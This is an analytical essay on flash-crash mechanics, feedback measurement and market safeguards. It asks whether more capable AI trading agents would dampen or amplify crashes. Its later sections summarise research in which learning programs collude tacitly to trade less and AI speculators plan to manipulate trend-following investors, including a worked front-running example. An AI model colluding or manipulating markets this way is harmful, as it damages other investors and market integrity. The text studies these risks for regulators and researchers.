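In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) tried to measure feedback from trading records using a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, some price changes have outside causes, such as news, and arrive at a steady background rate. Every price change also temporarily raises the chance of further changes, which can trigger more.

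The branching ratio is the average number of price changes that one price change triggers directly. With a ratio of 0.75, each outside event leads on average to four changes, including itself, so three-quarters of all changes are reactions. The arithmetic is the same as for the feedback gain, but the branching ratio counts price changes regardless of size or direction, so a small rise triggered by a large fall counts as a reaction.

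Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to 24 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price, which is halfway between the best buying and selling offers, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The ratio was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and settled between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. More trading alone did not explain the rise, because the estimates fell well below those from the real data when they kept each day's number of price changes but randomized their times within the day.

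The ratio behaved differently on two days with similar price falls and trading volumes. On 27 April 2010, when a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, it stayed normal. On 6 May, it climbed from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. At 0.95, each outside event would lead to about 20 price changes, compared with about four at 0.72.

Even a perfect estimate would not measure how much traders react to one another. The researchers acknowledge that a single fund splitting a large order into small ones also produces a run of related price changes. Waddell's sale involved thousands of separate trades, so the model's estimate of how much the market reacts to itself could include price changes that came from one fund's plan.

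Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, researchers at the Paris investment firm Capital Fund Management, disputed the supposed rise in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). They thought the short windows missed slow reactions, so they fitted two months of data at a time and let the influence of each change fade much more slowly. The ratio then stayed close to 1, the point at which almost all activity would be reaction, in every year from 1998 to 2011. Reactions had become faster, so more of them fell within half an hour.

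To check this explanation, they simulated markets in which the ratio stayed at 1 while reactions got faster, then applied the original method. The method gave a ratio below 1 that rose over the years, much like the published one. They accept that this result does not rule out a real increase in rapid feedback.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that estimating the model over long windows produces spurious feedback. Trading is busier on some days than others, and a model that assumes a constant background rate counts the extra trades on busy days as chains of reactions. They demonstrated this with simulated series whose true feedback ratios they knew.

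| Simulated series | True ratio | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random events with no feedback, at each day's real average rate | 0 | about 1 |
| Two stretches with different feedback, joined together | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two stretches with different feedback, joined together | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1 |

The usual statistical checks did not detect the mistake. Real news can cause the same error in the model. On 18 September 2007 the US central bank cut interest rates further than investors expected, and trading surged at once. Hardiman's method would count much of that surge as self-generated.

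This criticism seriously weakens the claim that the ratio is always near 1. Filimonov and Sornette stand by their own figure of 0.7 to 0.8, partly because they used short windows and left out days with scheduled economic announcements. But they say that a sudden change in the background rate biases any version of the model. Trading accelerated sharply on 6 May, well within their 10-minute windows, so the peak of 0.95 may be too high. The comparison with 27 April helps only in part, because the trading rate did not jump in the same way that day. Their 2012 data also recorded times only to the second, so when the price changed 194 times in one second at the peak, they had to place those changes at random within that second.

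Later studies let the background rate vary. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, strongly rejected a ratio of 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that assuming a steady rate had little effect on the estimated ratio in windows of up to two hours but could raise it by as much as 0.3 over several days. The ratio also tended to be higher when automated trading dominated and there was little news, as one would expect if programs cause much of the rapid feedback.

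Sornette worked on all of these replies, so confirmation by an independent group would be valuable. For now, the evidence better supports the view that rapid feedback is substantial but normally well below 1. None of these estimates gives the gain in a crash, because the ratio is based on counts of small changes on mostly ordinary days and may miss loss limits that no trader has yet reached. *The Excess Volatility Puzzle Explained by Financial Noise Amplification from Endogenous Feedbacks* (Sornette and Wehrli, 2021) comes closer to measuring the size of moves by dividing the variance of price changes into an outside part and a feedback part.

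### When each trader slightly misjudges the others

The rules described so far work as intended, and their owners need not be mistaken about the market. In another type of crash, every trader has a reasonable but slightly wrong model of how prices move. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (Bayraktar and Munk, 2017) studies traders who each have to close a position by a deadline. Each trader believes that the price depends on its own trades, random noise, and a steady effect from everyone else's trades. In fact, the price depends on all of their trades, and each trader may speed up or slow down in response to the price.

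Some traders are unsure how strong the outside pressure on the price is and revise their estimate as they watch the price move. If it falls further than their own selling should have moved it, they conclude that others are pushing it down and sell faster to get ahead of them. This lowers the price further, which seems to confirm their conclusion.

A simplified example shows why the number of traders matters. Suppose ten funds are selling, and each correctly estimates that its own sales lower the price by 0.1%. The price falls by 1%, so each fund sees a fall of 0.9% that its own sales don't explain. If each fund sells 10% faster for every 0.1% of unexplained fall, they all speed up by 90%, which lowers the price by another 0.9%. The second fall is 0.9 times the first, a gain of 0.9. With two funds following the same rule, the gain would be only 0.1, and with twelve it would be 1.1, so each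 fall would cause a larger one.

In Bayraktar and Munk's full model, every trader believes a crash is impossible, yet in some cases one is practically certain. In other cases, the same kind of trader closes its position roughly as planned. Crashes are more likely when traders revise their beliefs too readily, worry too little about risk, or badly underestimate how much their combined trading moves the price. Traders who feel certain about the outside push on the price sell on a fixed schedule without speeding up, although their sales still move it.

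The model shows that such a crash is possible, not that one has happened. Its price falls or rises without limit, which no real price does, and it has no traders who buy when shares become cheap. Bayraktar and Munk do not fit the model to trading data.

Bayraktar and Munk classify these misjudgements as human error and cite the SEC's view that errors cause most mini flash crashes. This is fair in that better beliefs would have prevented the crash, but they use "error" much more broadly than to mean a mistyped order or a missing limit. A fund cannot see how many others are selling, what deadlines they face or how they will react to a fall. Its model may also have predicted prices well for months, because on most days few others were selling at the same time.

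A firm is incompetent if it keeps selling faster while the price moves far outside what it predicted. A prudent firm would set a maximum pace or stop to reconsider, which could prevent the crash in this model. It is harder to blame anyone for the smaller misjudgement that starts the process, because to avoid it a firm would need to know its competitors' plans, which depend partly on what they expect the firm to do.

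## Whether more capable trading agents would prevent such crashes

More capable trading programs would make fewer of the misjudgements that Bayraktar and Munk describe, and could probably have prevented several of the triggers since 2010. It is much less certain that they would weaken the amplifiers, because most of those came from programs and people doing what was best for their own firms.

A capable agent here means a program that forecasts prices and other traders' reactions well and chooses its own trades with little supervision. Researchers have experimented with two kinds. Reinforcement-learning programs start without a strategy and learn by trial and error which actions earn money. Language models, trained on huge amounts of text, work out in words what to do in the situation a prompt describes.

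### What better agents would have done

On 6 May 2010, a capable agent selling for Waddell could have noticed that much of the heavy trading was the same contracts changing hands again, and slowed down. Waddell would have gained too, because a large seller gets less money when its own selling lowers the price. An agent that foresees other traders' reactions therefore has a selfish reason to sell gently. If every 1% fall leads other traders to sell enough to lower the price by another 0.8%, an agent that planned only for its own effect of 1% would end up lowering the price by 5%.

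Capable agents could also buy what others were selling too cheaply. In August 2015, one S&P 500 fund lost about a quarter of its value while a larger fund with the same holdings was down by less than 8%. Anyone who could value those holdings quickly and trade before the next pause stood to earn more than 20%. Such purchases lower the feedback gain, which is the further fall that each 1% fall provokes. Suppose a 1% fall provokes sales that take off another 0.8%, and capable buyers then reverse 0.3 points of that. The gain drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and the total fall shrinks from 5% to 2%.

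Careful agents would also fall for false headlines less often, provided their owners let them take the time to check.

Some experiments support this optimism. In laboratory markets, people often bid an artificial asset far above the value of the dividends it will pay. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that large bubbles did not appear when language models traded instead, even when the researchers changed the dividends or let the models repeat the experiment. The models' written strategies varied less than people's and relied more on the asset's underlying value. But these experiments tested for bubbles rather than flash crashes, and traders who refuse to overpay may still have to sell when a lender or a risk limit requires it.

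Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested whether learning programs would buy the shares that other people were selling, a situation closer to a crash. They simulated a market in ten US shares, using real data to estimate how ordinary investors' demand responds to prices. The programs learned how much of their money to put into a share with no prior knowledge of how prices form. The researchers compared them with ideal traders who understood the market perfectly.

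The programs learned a roughly correct strategy, buying more when public information pointed to a higher return and holding back when their own orders were large enough to move the price. Their trading also made prices react less to temporary changes in supply, which helps a market absorb a large sale.

The more programs there were, however, the further they fell short of the ideal. Each program learns by trying out trades, some of them mistaken, and these trades move the prices that the other programs learn from. As a result, prices reacted more sharply to supply shocks than they would have with ideal traders. Better learning methods might reduce this problem, so it is not a reason to reject capable agents. But a firm that tests its program alone on past prices will probably overestimate how well it will trade alongside other learning programs.

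The simulated traders also made each decision for a single period and never faced a lender's demand during that period. Gufler and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that capable traders cushion a large sale when they are free to buy, but many traders in the worst crashes were not free to do so.

### When leaving is the best choice for one firm

A capable agent pursues whatever aim its owner gives it. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had language models with different strategies compete in a simulated order book and found that they followed those strategies consistently. An agent told to keep its holdings small, or to follow trends, will probably do so reliably, including in a crash.

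Owners of trading agents have good reasons to give them instructions that hurt the market. In the French crashes that Bellia and colleagues studied, market makers earned very little for supporting prices compared with the losses they risked. Better forecasts would not change that imbalance, and might make market makers leave the market earlier.

Suppose a market maker earns two cents on each share it buys and resells. If the price has a 1% chance of dropping by a dollar before the resale, the average loss is one cent and the trade is worth making. If the chance rises to 5%, the average loss is five cents and the market maker should stop buying. A program that forecasts well stops at once, while one that forecasts badly might go on buying for several seconds, which costs its owner money but helps everyone who needs to sell.

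The same skill would also bring the more capable program back sooner, once the price had fallen far enough to justify the risk. Nobody knows whether the earlier exit or the earlier return would have the larger effect. But when an order book is as empty as the E-mini's was at its low in May 2010, buyers who leave a few seconds early may do more harm than they can undo by returning quickly.

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put AI investors into a standard economic model of mutual fund withdrawals, where one investor's best choice depends on what the others do. This example uses their rules with invented numbers.

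A hundred investors have each put $1 into a fund, and 60 of them may leave early. By the end of the year, the fund's assets will have grown by 10%. Anyone who leaves early gets $1 back. To raise that dollar, however, the fund has to give up $1.50 of assets, because they are hard to sell quickly. Those who stay share what is left. If W investors leave, each person who stays receives:

1.10 × (100 − 1.5 × W) / (100 − W)

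| Others who leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.10 | $1.00 | Stay |
| 10 | $1.04 | $1.00 | Stay |
| 20 | $0.96 | $1.00 | Leave |
| 40 | $0.73 | $1.00 | Leave |
| 59 | $0.31 | $1.00 | Leave |

Once 16 others leave, a sensible investor leaves too. If all 60 leave, they take out $60 and the remaining 40 share $11. The group ends up with $71 instead of the $110 it would have had if everyone had waited. Each of the 60 made the right choice given what the others did, so making any one of them more intelligent would not have helped.

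Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learning programs, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each action. When everyone knew how strong the fund's assets were, both kinds of investor left if the assets were very weak and stayed if they were very strong. In between, either staying or leaving can be the best choice, as in the table. In that middle range, the Q-learning programs all switched between leaving and staying at one sharp cutoff. The language models received identical prompts, but their written reasoning gave different forecasts of what the others would do, and only some of them left. The researchers take this disagreement as a sign that the models were not just repeating textbook solutions.

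The language models and the Q-learning programs differed most when the fund's investments could fail. In theory, this risk should not matter to investors who care only about the average return. The language models calculated that average and behaved as before, but the Q-learning programs left the fund far too often, sometimes even when the assets were strong enough that leaving made no sense in the theoretical model.

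Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option that once gave a bad result. Suppose a program's score for staying is $1.05 and it moves the score a tenth of the way towards each new result. One failure that pays nothing lowers the score to about $0.95, below the certain $1 from leaving. The program then nearly always leaves, so it rarely sees the good outcomes that would correct its score. Sound reasoning removed this fault, which is evidence that some kinds of capability make a run less likely.

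The results for language models were less reassuring when each investor had only a private, imprecise estimate of the assets' strength. The models withdrew when their estimates fell below nearly the same cutoff that the theory's ideal investors use, and those investors withdraw more often than is best for the whole group. Anand and colleagues call these excess withdrawals fragility. The language models' fragility rose steadily as the assets became harder to sell, as the theory predicts. Better agents can prevent the extra runs caused by poor learning, but not those caused by the payoffs.

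A fund run is slower and simpler than a flash crash, and the investors here make one choice instead of trading continuously. But market makers in a falling market face a similar problem, because staying is much safer if the others stay too.

### Collusion through skill and through faulty learning

Capable agents might also harm other traders by cooperating with one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several Q-learning programs had access to an asset's true value. If the programs compete, each buys heavily whenever the asset is cheap, and the price soon reaches that value. But they all earn more if each buys only a little, because the asset then stays cheap for longer.

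The programs often ended up buying too little although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. As Gufler and colleagues summarise the research, there were two separate causes:

- Price triggers. The programs traded gently as long as the price stayed within a certain range. If it moved further, which suggested that one of them had traded too much, they all traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. The threat of this price war kept each program in line.
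- A learning bias. A program that tried a large trade sometimes lost money because other people's random orders moved the price against it. It gave large trades a low score and stopped trying them, so it never discovered that they paid on average. The programs all had the same bias, and they all became too cautious.

The first kind of collusion depends on skill, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji found it only where prices reflected information poorly and there was little random trading to obscure what rivals were doing. The second kind comes from a learning bias that happens to be profitable, and it persisted in noisier markets. A more capable program would overcome the bias but might also be better at detecting rivals' trades and enforcing the price triggers. Improving the agents could therefore remove the second kind of collusion while making the first more common.

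Both kinds pose an indirect danger of crashes, because programs that trade less on their information will also buy less when a price falls below the asset's value. This restraint earns their owners more but leaves everyone else with a less liquid market and less accurate prices.

### Profiting from other traders' rules

An agent that can foresee forced sales can profit by selling before them or by buying cheaply afterwards, which supports the price.

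Suppose a share is worth $100 and a fund's risk rules require it to sell once the price reaches $97. The fund's sale will push the price to $90. An agent borrows shares and sells them, which pushes the price from $100 to $97 and earns it $98.50 per share on average. The fund then sells, and the agent buys the shares back for about $91, a profit of $7.50 each. The agent's purchases help the price recover, but the price would not have fallen without its earlier sales. Setting off such sales on purpose may be illegal manipulation, but an agent that sells early because it expects a fall can produce the same result.

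Bradford De Long and three other economists made a similar point about human speculators in 1990. They pointed out that an informed speculator may do best by buying an asset that is already fairly priced, if this attracts trend followers who will buy it for even more. Clever traders can therefore sometimes make more money by encouraging other people's mistakes before trading against them, whereas the usual claim that they steady a market assumes that they trade against those mistakes from the start.

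New research by Dou and Goldstein applies this to AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Planning matters because the first step often looks like a mistake. For example, a program that plans ahead would pay $103 for an asset worth $100 if it expected to sell at $107, whereas one that judged each trade separately would not.

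The research concerns what such programs could do, and real markets would limit them. A planner loses money if the trend followers do not arrive, or if another informed trader sells before it does. But the damage from these strategies grows with the agents' skill, unlike most software errors, which become rarer as skill improves. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed manipulation by self-learning algorithms among the dangers of AI in a speech on 16 November, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

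### Good models that make the same mistake

When many traders judge a price independently, their errors partly cancel out. If they make the same errors, adding more traders helps very little. For n traders with a typical error of e and a correlation of ρ between any two traders' errors, the typical error of their average is:

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

| One trader's typical error | Correlation between errors | Typical error of 100 traders' average |
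|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.33% |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.17% |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.39% |

Each trader in the last row is twice as accurate as in the second row, yet the group's error is larger because the traders are more alike. A million traders with the same correlation would still have a group error of at least 0.39%.

Ross and So (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market of language models with different levels of ability. They found that the leading models' behaviour was correlated, and that the correlation increased with capability. They suggest that shared training and design are the cause. Adding more AI traders reduced the market's risk when their shared reasoning was accurate, but acting alike became a liability when they all received the same misinformation.

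Both results fit the false headlines of 2013 and 2025. Agreement among agents helps when they all correctly reject a false report, because the market then barely moves. But capable models reading the same news feeds might well have all accepted the 2025 tariff report, which was the more plausible of the two. The people and older programs that traded on it were more varied, and some of them presumably had doubts.

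Similar models do not always act alike, however. The identically prompted models in Anand and colleagues' fund made different predictions about what the others would do. Perhaps models tend to give similar answers when a question has one right answer, such as what a share is worth, and different answers when they have to predict one another's choices. That would make crashes harder to prevent, because agents could agree on the value of a falling share and still be unable to predict whether the others were about to buy it. One simulation and one fund experiment are not enough to establish this pattern, though.

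Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, go further and claim that the danger accelerates as more institutions adopt AI. Their central formula has the same form as the feedback formula:

r = φ × ρ × β / λ′

total loss = first loss / (1 − r)

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and ρ is how much their signals (the information they trade on) share the same errors. β measures how strongly AI predictions alter what they predict. For example, a forecast that a company is weak might make lenders charge it more, which makes it weaker. λ′ is price impact, or how far an order moves the price. Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

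The result depends heavily on two of these assumptions. If predictions have no effect on what they predict, β is zero and so is r. Meng and Chen say that shared signals alone then make prices more volatile but do not amplify the risk. The effect of predictions on what they predict may matter over months, but a company's business does not change in the four and a half minutes of a flash crash.

Meng and Chen's claim that risk accelerates depends on assuming that price impact shrinks as more institutions adopt AI. Lower price impact means that a given order moves the price less, which normally makes a market safer, but in their formula it makes r larger. They define λ as price impact in one place but elsewhere call it market depth, which is the opposite, and they treat its decline as a loss of depth. Until they resolve this inconsistency, their claim is hard to accept.

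Meng and Chen also tested the model on US institutions' quarterly reports of their holdings from 2013 to 2024. Returns at the institutions they classed as AI users were about as similar in stressful quarters as in calm ones, while the spread of other institutions' returns grew by about 40% in stressful quarters. This would be expected if AI users shared their errors all the time, though Meng and Chen acknowledge that the data contain few crises. Quarterly reports also can't show what happens within minutes, so the paper is best read as a theory of slow convergence between institutions. Meng and Chen also say that moderate or varied use of AI can improve markets.

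### What the Bank of England has said

In 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed in a letter of 1 April, saying that it was running simulations and working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a focus of those tests was to be herding, in which many traders make the same trades at the same time.

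In June, the deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents that respond in similar ways to the same prompts or events could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their aims drifted from the original ones. Drifting aims would be closer to a fault in one firm's system, but similar responses could do damage even if no system was faulty. Breeden also said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She raised the possibility of market-wide halts for AI trading.

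The simulation work became BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The Bank of England and Germany's central bank are partners in the project, which was still under way in June. BIS plans to compare the models with simple programs that follow fixed rules, identify what makes the models act alike, and see whether they amplify stress. Comparing the models with simple programs, which most existing experiments don't do, would help to show whether more capable agents are safer.

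Jonathan Hall is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. His May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, considered how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's article of the same title reported his concern that "deep trading agents" might collude undetected or amplify shocks. In October 2025, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

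By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning is compatible with the earlier statement, which described what such agents were doing at the time rather than what they could do.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's November assessment that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, and that harm could arise even if each system worked as intended. Such harm would be an interaction effect. The committee also judged that firms still make only limited use of such agents in the most important parts of the financial system.

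The Bank of England's October survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), supports that judgement. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. According to Business Quarter, 46% had agents that could act within set limits and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy.

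These figures cover all kinds of financial business, so they do not show how many agents trade or how much. A count of firms can also understate the risk, because a single firm can be as large as Knight Capital was. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that language models already account for a large part of market feedback in the UK. The Bank bases its warnings on reasoning and early experiments, not on a record of crashes caused by AI agents.

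### The 2010 crash as a warning about AI

Writers on AI safety often use the Flash Crash of May 2010 as an early example of what AI agents could do together. Lewis Hammond and several dozen co-authors cite it in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, as a case of trading programs entering an unintended feedback loop. The trading records support this description.

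But we can learn little from the crash about whether greater capability makes such loops better or worse. The 16 high-frequency accounts traded much as usual that day, and people made some of the most harmful decisions when they chose not to resume trading after automatic pauses. The crash of October 1987 was much larger and happened without high-speed programs.

Meng and Chen cite the study of those accounts by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues as documenting algorithmic amplification. That is a fair inference from its data, but the citation could easily lead readers to think that the programs had malfunctioned or behaved unusually, which the study does not find.

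In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws the lesson from the sale that a program may keep acting on a normally sound assumption, such as that heavy trading means high liquidity, after it has stopped being true. More capable agents could solve this problem. It fits the regulators' account of Waddell's program, though Nanex disputes that account. Bostrom adds that automation also helped to end the crash, through the exchange's automatic halt, but data from Aldrich and colleagues cast some doubt on this.

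The 2010 crash is relevant to AI mainly because of the limits owners set on how much their programs could hold, rather than how the programs worked. The high-frequency firms were willing to hold only a small fraction of what Waddell was selling. If the firms set the same limits for far more capable agents, those agents might forecast the fall more accurately but could buy no more than the 2010 programs could.

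## Controls on firms and controls on markets

Another way to judge what caused a trading crash is to ask what would have prevented it. If a control inside one firm would have been enough, the cause was probably a single-system error. If prices would have collapsed even with such controls at every firm, only an exchange or a regulator could have stopped the fall, which points to an interaction effect. This test needs care because market controls can also limit the harm from an error. In June 2010, a few mistaken trades in Washington Post shares at about twice the normal price triggered the first single-stock pause under US exchanges' new rules.

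### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. A broker with direct access to a market must now block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

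In this example, a firm limits each order to $5 million and to a price within 5% of the last trade, which was at $50. It also limits its total exposure to $100 million, and it has already used $98.5 million of that when four orders arrive one after another.

| Order | Value | Total exposure if sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 20,000 shares at $50 | $1 million | $99.5 million | Sent |
| Buy 200,000 shares at $50 | $10 million | $109.5 million | Blocked: too large |
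| Buy 20,000 shares at $55 | $1.1 million | $100.6 million | Blocked: price 10% too high, and over the total |
| Buy 20,000 shares at $50 | $1 million | $100.5 million | Blocked: over the total |

When a program keeps sending identical orders, only a running total can show that it has sent too many. The total must include orders that are still waiting to trade, since a fast program can send thousands of them before it receives the result of the first.

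Brokers had to comply with most of the SEC's market access rule from July 2011, a year before Knight Capital's router ran without a working limit on the firm's exposure. According to the SEC, Knight also omitted the required statement that its controls complied with the rule from its 2012 annual certification.

A limit can also be too high to prevent errors. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over trading errors that had caused at least 15 sudden price moves between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill's limit allowed a single order for 5 million shares of one of the stocks involved, which traded about 79,000 shares a day.

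The firms and their supervisors are to blame for these failures, which do not show that firms are unable to prevent their own errors. The sale that preceded the May 2010 crash is different, because a well-run broker would probably have let it through. Waddell & Reed's trades averaged about 12 contracts, or roughly $650,000, and a $75 billion portfolio could easily support the whole order. A pre-trade control can check whether an order is plausible and whether the firm sending it can afford it, but not how many other traders are about to sell.

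### Kill switches

A kill switch stops all of a firm's trading by blocking new orders and cancelling those still waiting at the exchanges. Staff can trigger it, or software can trigger it when losses or positions pass a limit. Many exchanges offer their own version so they can cut off a firm whose systems no longer respond.

Pressing the switch can itself cause a loss. Suppose an arbitrageur has bought $20 million of index futures and is about to sell the matching shares. If someone presses the switch at that moment, the firm is left with unhedged futures, and a 3% fall costs it $600,000. Staff who are unsure whether a program is faulty therefore have a reason to wait, so firms need to decide in advance when to press the switch.

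A kill switch is almost a complete remedy for an error like Knight's, because it stops the unwanted orders whatever the bug is, but it can do harm in a crash caused by interaction. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares, and each has a switch that trips after a 3% fall. If a fault trips one firm's switch, offers for 9,000 shares remain, but if the market falls by 3%, all ten switches trip and no offers remain. The automatic pauses at many firms in May 2010 had much the same effect, although each pause was sensible for the firm that used it.

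### Testing rules in Europe and what supervisors found

European law makes a kill switch compulsory for firms that trade by algorithm. The detailed standards are in a regulation known as RTS 6, which Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* identifies as Delegated Regulation 2017/589. They have applied since January 2018, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU. They add several duties concerning how firms test and install programs:

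- A firm must test a program away from live trading before its first use and before any substantial change.
- It must confirm that the program works properly with each exchange's systems.
- It must introduce the program under preset limits on, for example, the value of its orders and the size of its positions.
- At least once a year it must assess its own controls and test whether its systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the past six months.

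Knight would have benefited from a cautious introduction of this kind, because it let its new code trade at full scale on the first morning. The standards also try to address interaction by requiring a firm's tests to ensure that its program does not contribute to disorderly trading. But in a test on recorded prices, the prices do not respond when the program sells, and doubling the traffic tests the capacity of the firm's computers but not how its competitors would react.

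The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has reviewed compliance twice. In 2018 it asked for better documentation and identification of algorithmic trading, and in August 2023 it told chief executives in a letter that these controls were a priority, according to Katten. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered principal trading firms, which it describes as a major source of liquidity and a link between separate markets.

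The FCA's review covered ten firms. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most understood their duties, but that the regulator found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* adds that many firms had improved their governance since 2018. The FCA also required formal attestations from two firms to ensure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

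Some firms were still falling short in testing and deployment, where Knight went wrong, more than seven years after the standards took effect. Ten firms are too few to represent the industry, though, and a firm with poor documents may still trade without accidents. Citigroup's London arm was subject to the British version of the standards when it sold shares by mistake in 2022. More errors of this type are likely, even though firms know how to prevent them.

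### Price bands for single stocks

Two weeks after the May 2010 crash, the SEC's chair told a Senate committee that the exchanges planned to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved more than 10% in the previous five minutes (Schapiro 2010, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*). The pauses began that June. Their obvious weakness was that somebody had to trade at a bad price before a pause could start.

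In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which block trades outside set limits. The limits are usually 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes for large companies and many funds, and 10% for most other shares. They are wider for very cheap shares and, in some cases, near the close. If the price stays at a limit, trading pauses for at least five minutes, as happened in August 2015. The stock's main exchange then collects orders and reopens trading with an auction.

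Suppose a share has averaged $40 and its order book has almost emptied, leaving a bid for 100 shares at $39.90 and the next bid at one cent. If the lower price limit is $38 and someone places an order to sell 300 shares at any price, the first 100 sell for $39.90, but the other 200 cannot sell for a cent. They remain available to any buyer who arrives during the next five minutes.

Price bands also slow larger falls. On 6 May 2010, according to Schapiro, Procter & Gamble's shares dropped by about 36% and 3M's by about 18%. If trading pauses for five minutes each time a share falls 5%, then reopens at the price where it stopped, a 36% loss takes nine falls and eight pauses, or at least 40 minutes. In the actual crash, most shares had recovered within about 15 minutes.

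No single exchange can provide this protection. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange already had its own speed bump, which switched a fast-moving stock from automatic to manual trading, while other exchanges kept trading as usual. Schapiro reported, without taking a side, that some people thought the speed bump had reduced liquidity by sending orders to those exchanges, while others thought it had attracted buyers. Either way, sellers could avoid the delay by trading elsewhere, which is why the later bands apply on every exchange.

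Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the new pauses in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). They used Nasdaq order-book records and a comparison group to separate the effect of a pause from that of the price move before it. Pauses tended to break a price trend and helped traders find a new price. But after a pause, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

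These results fit an interaction effect better than a software error. Stopping one faulty program should let the market return to normal, but traders who withdrew because they were uncertain may still be uncertain five minutes later. The study also helps explain why pauses caused arbitrageurs so much trouble in August 2015. Exchanges have since changed how trading reopens after a pause. Other markets now wait for the main exchange's auction, and that auction can set a price further from the last one.

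### Market-wide halts

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. The halts are now triggered when the S&P 500 falls past set thresholds from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

In 2010 the first threshold for a market-wide trading halt was a 10% fall in the Dow. The Dow's largest fall on 6 May was 9.16%, as Schapiro noted, so trading continued. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that halt no longer applied after 2:30 pm. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its low, which would trigger a halt today. Such a halt would prevent many of the trades at absurd prices in individual shares, though most prices recovered just as quickly without one.

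The current thresholds took effect in 2013, and nobody saw them in use until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | 9.5% down |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | 12.0% down |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | 5.2% down |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market. The index never reached the second threshold, which is consistent with that view. But the members were judging their own system, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those four days without halts. On two of the days, the market closed well below the level at which trading had halted. The pandemic was lasting bad news, so a halt could give people time to think but could not reverse the losses.

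A trading halt may even speed up the fall that triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and three co-authors, explains this with a mathematical model in which optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. While the market is open, an indebted investor can sell a little after each fall. This is impossible during a halt, so the investor has to sell beforehand to reduce the debt.

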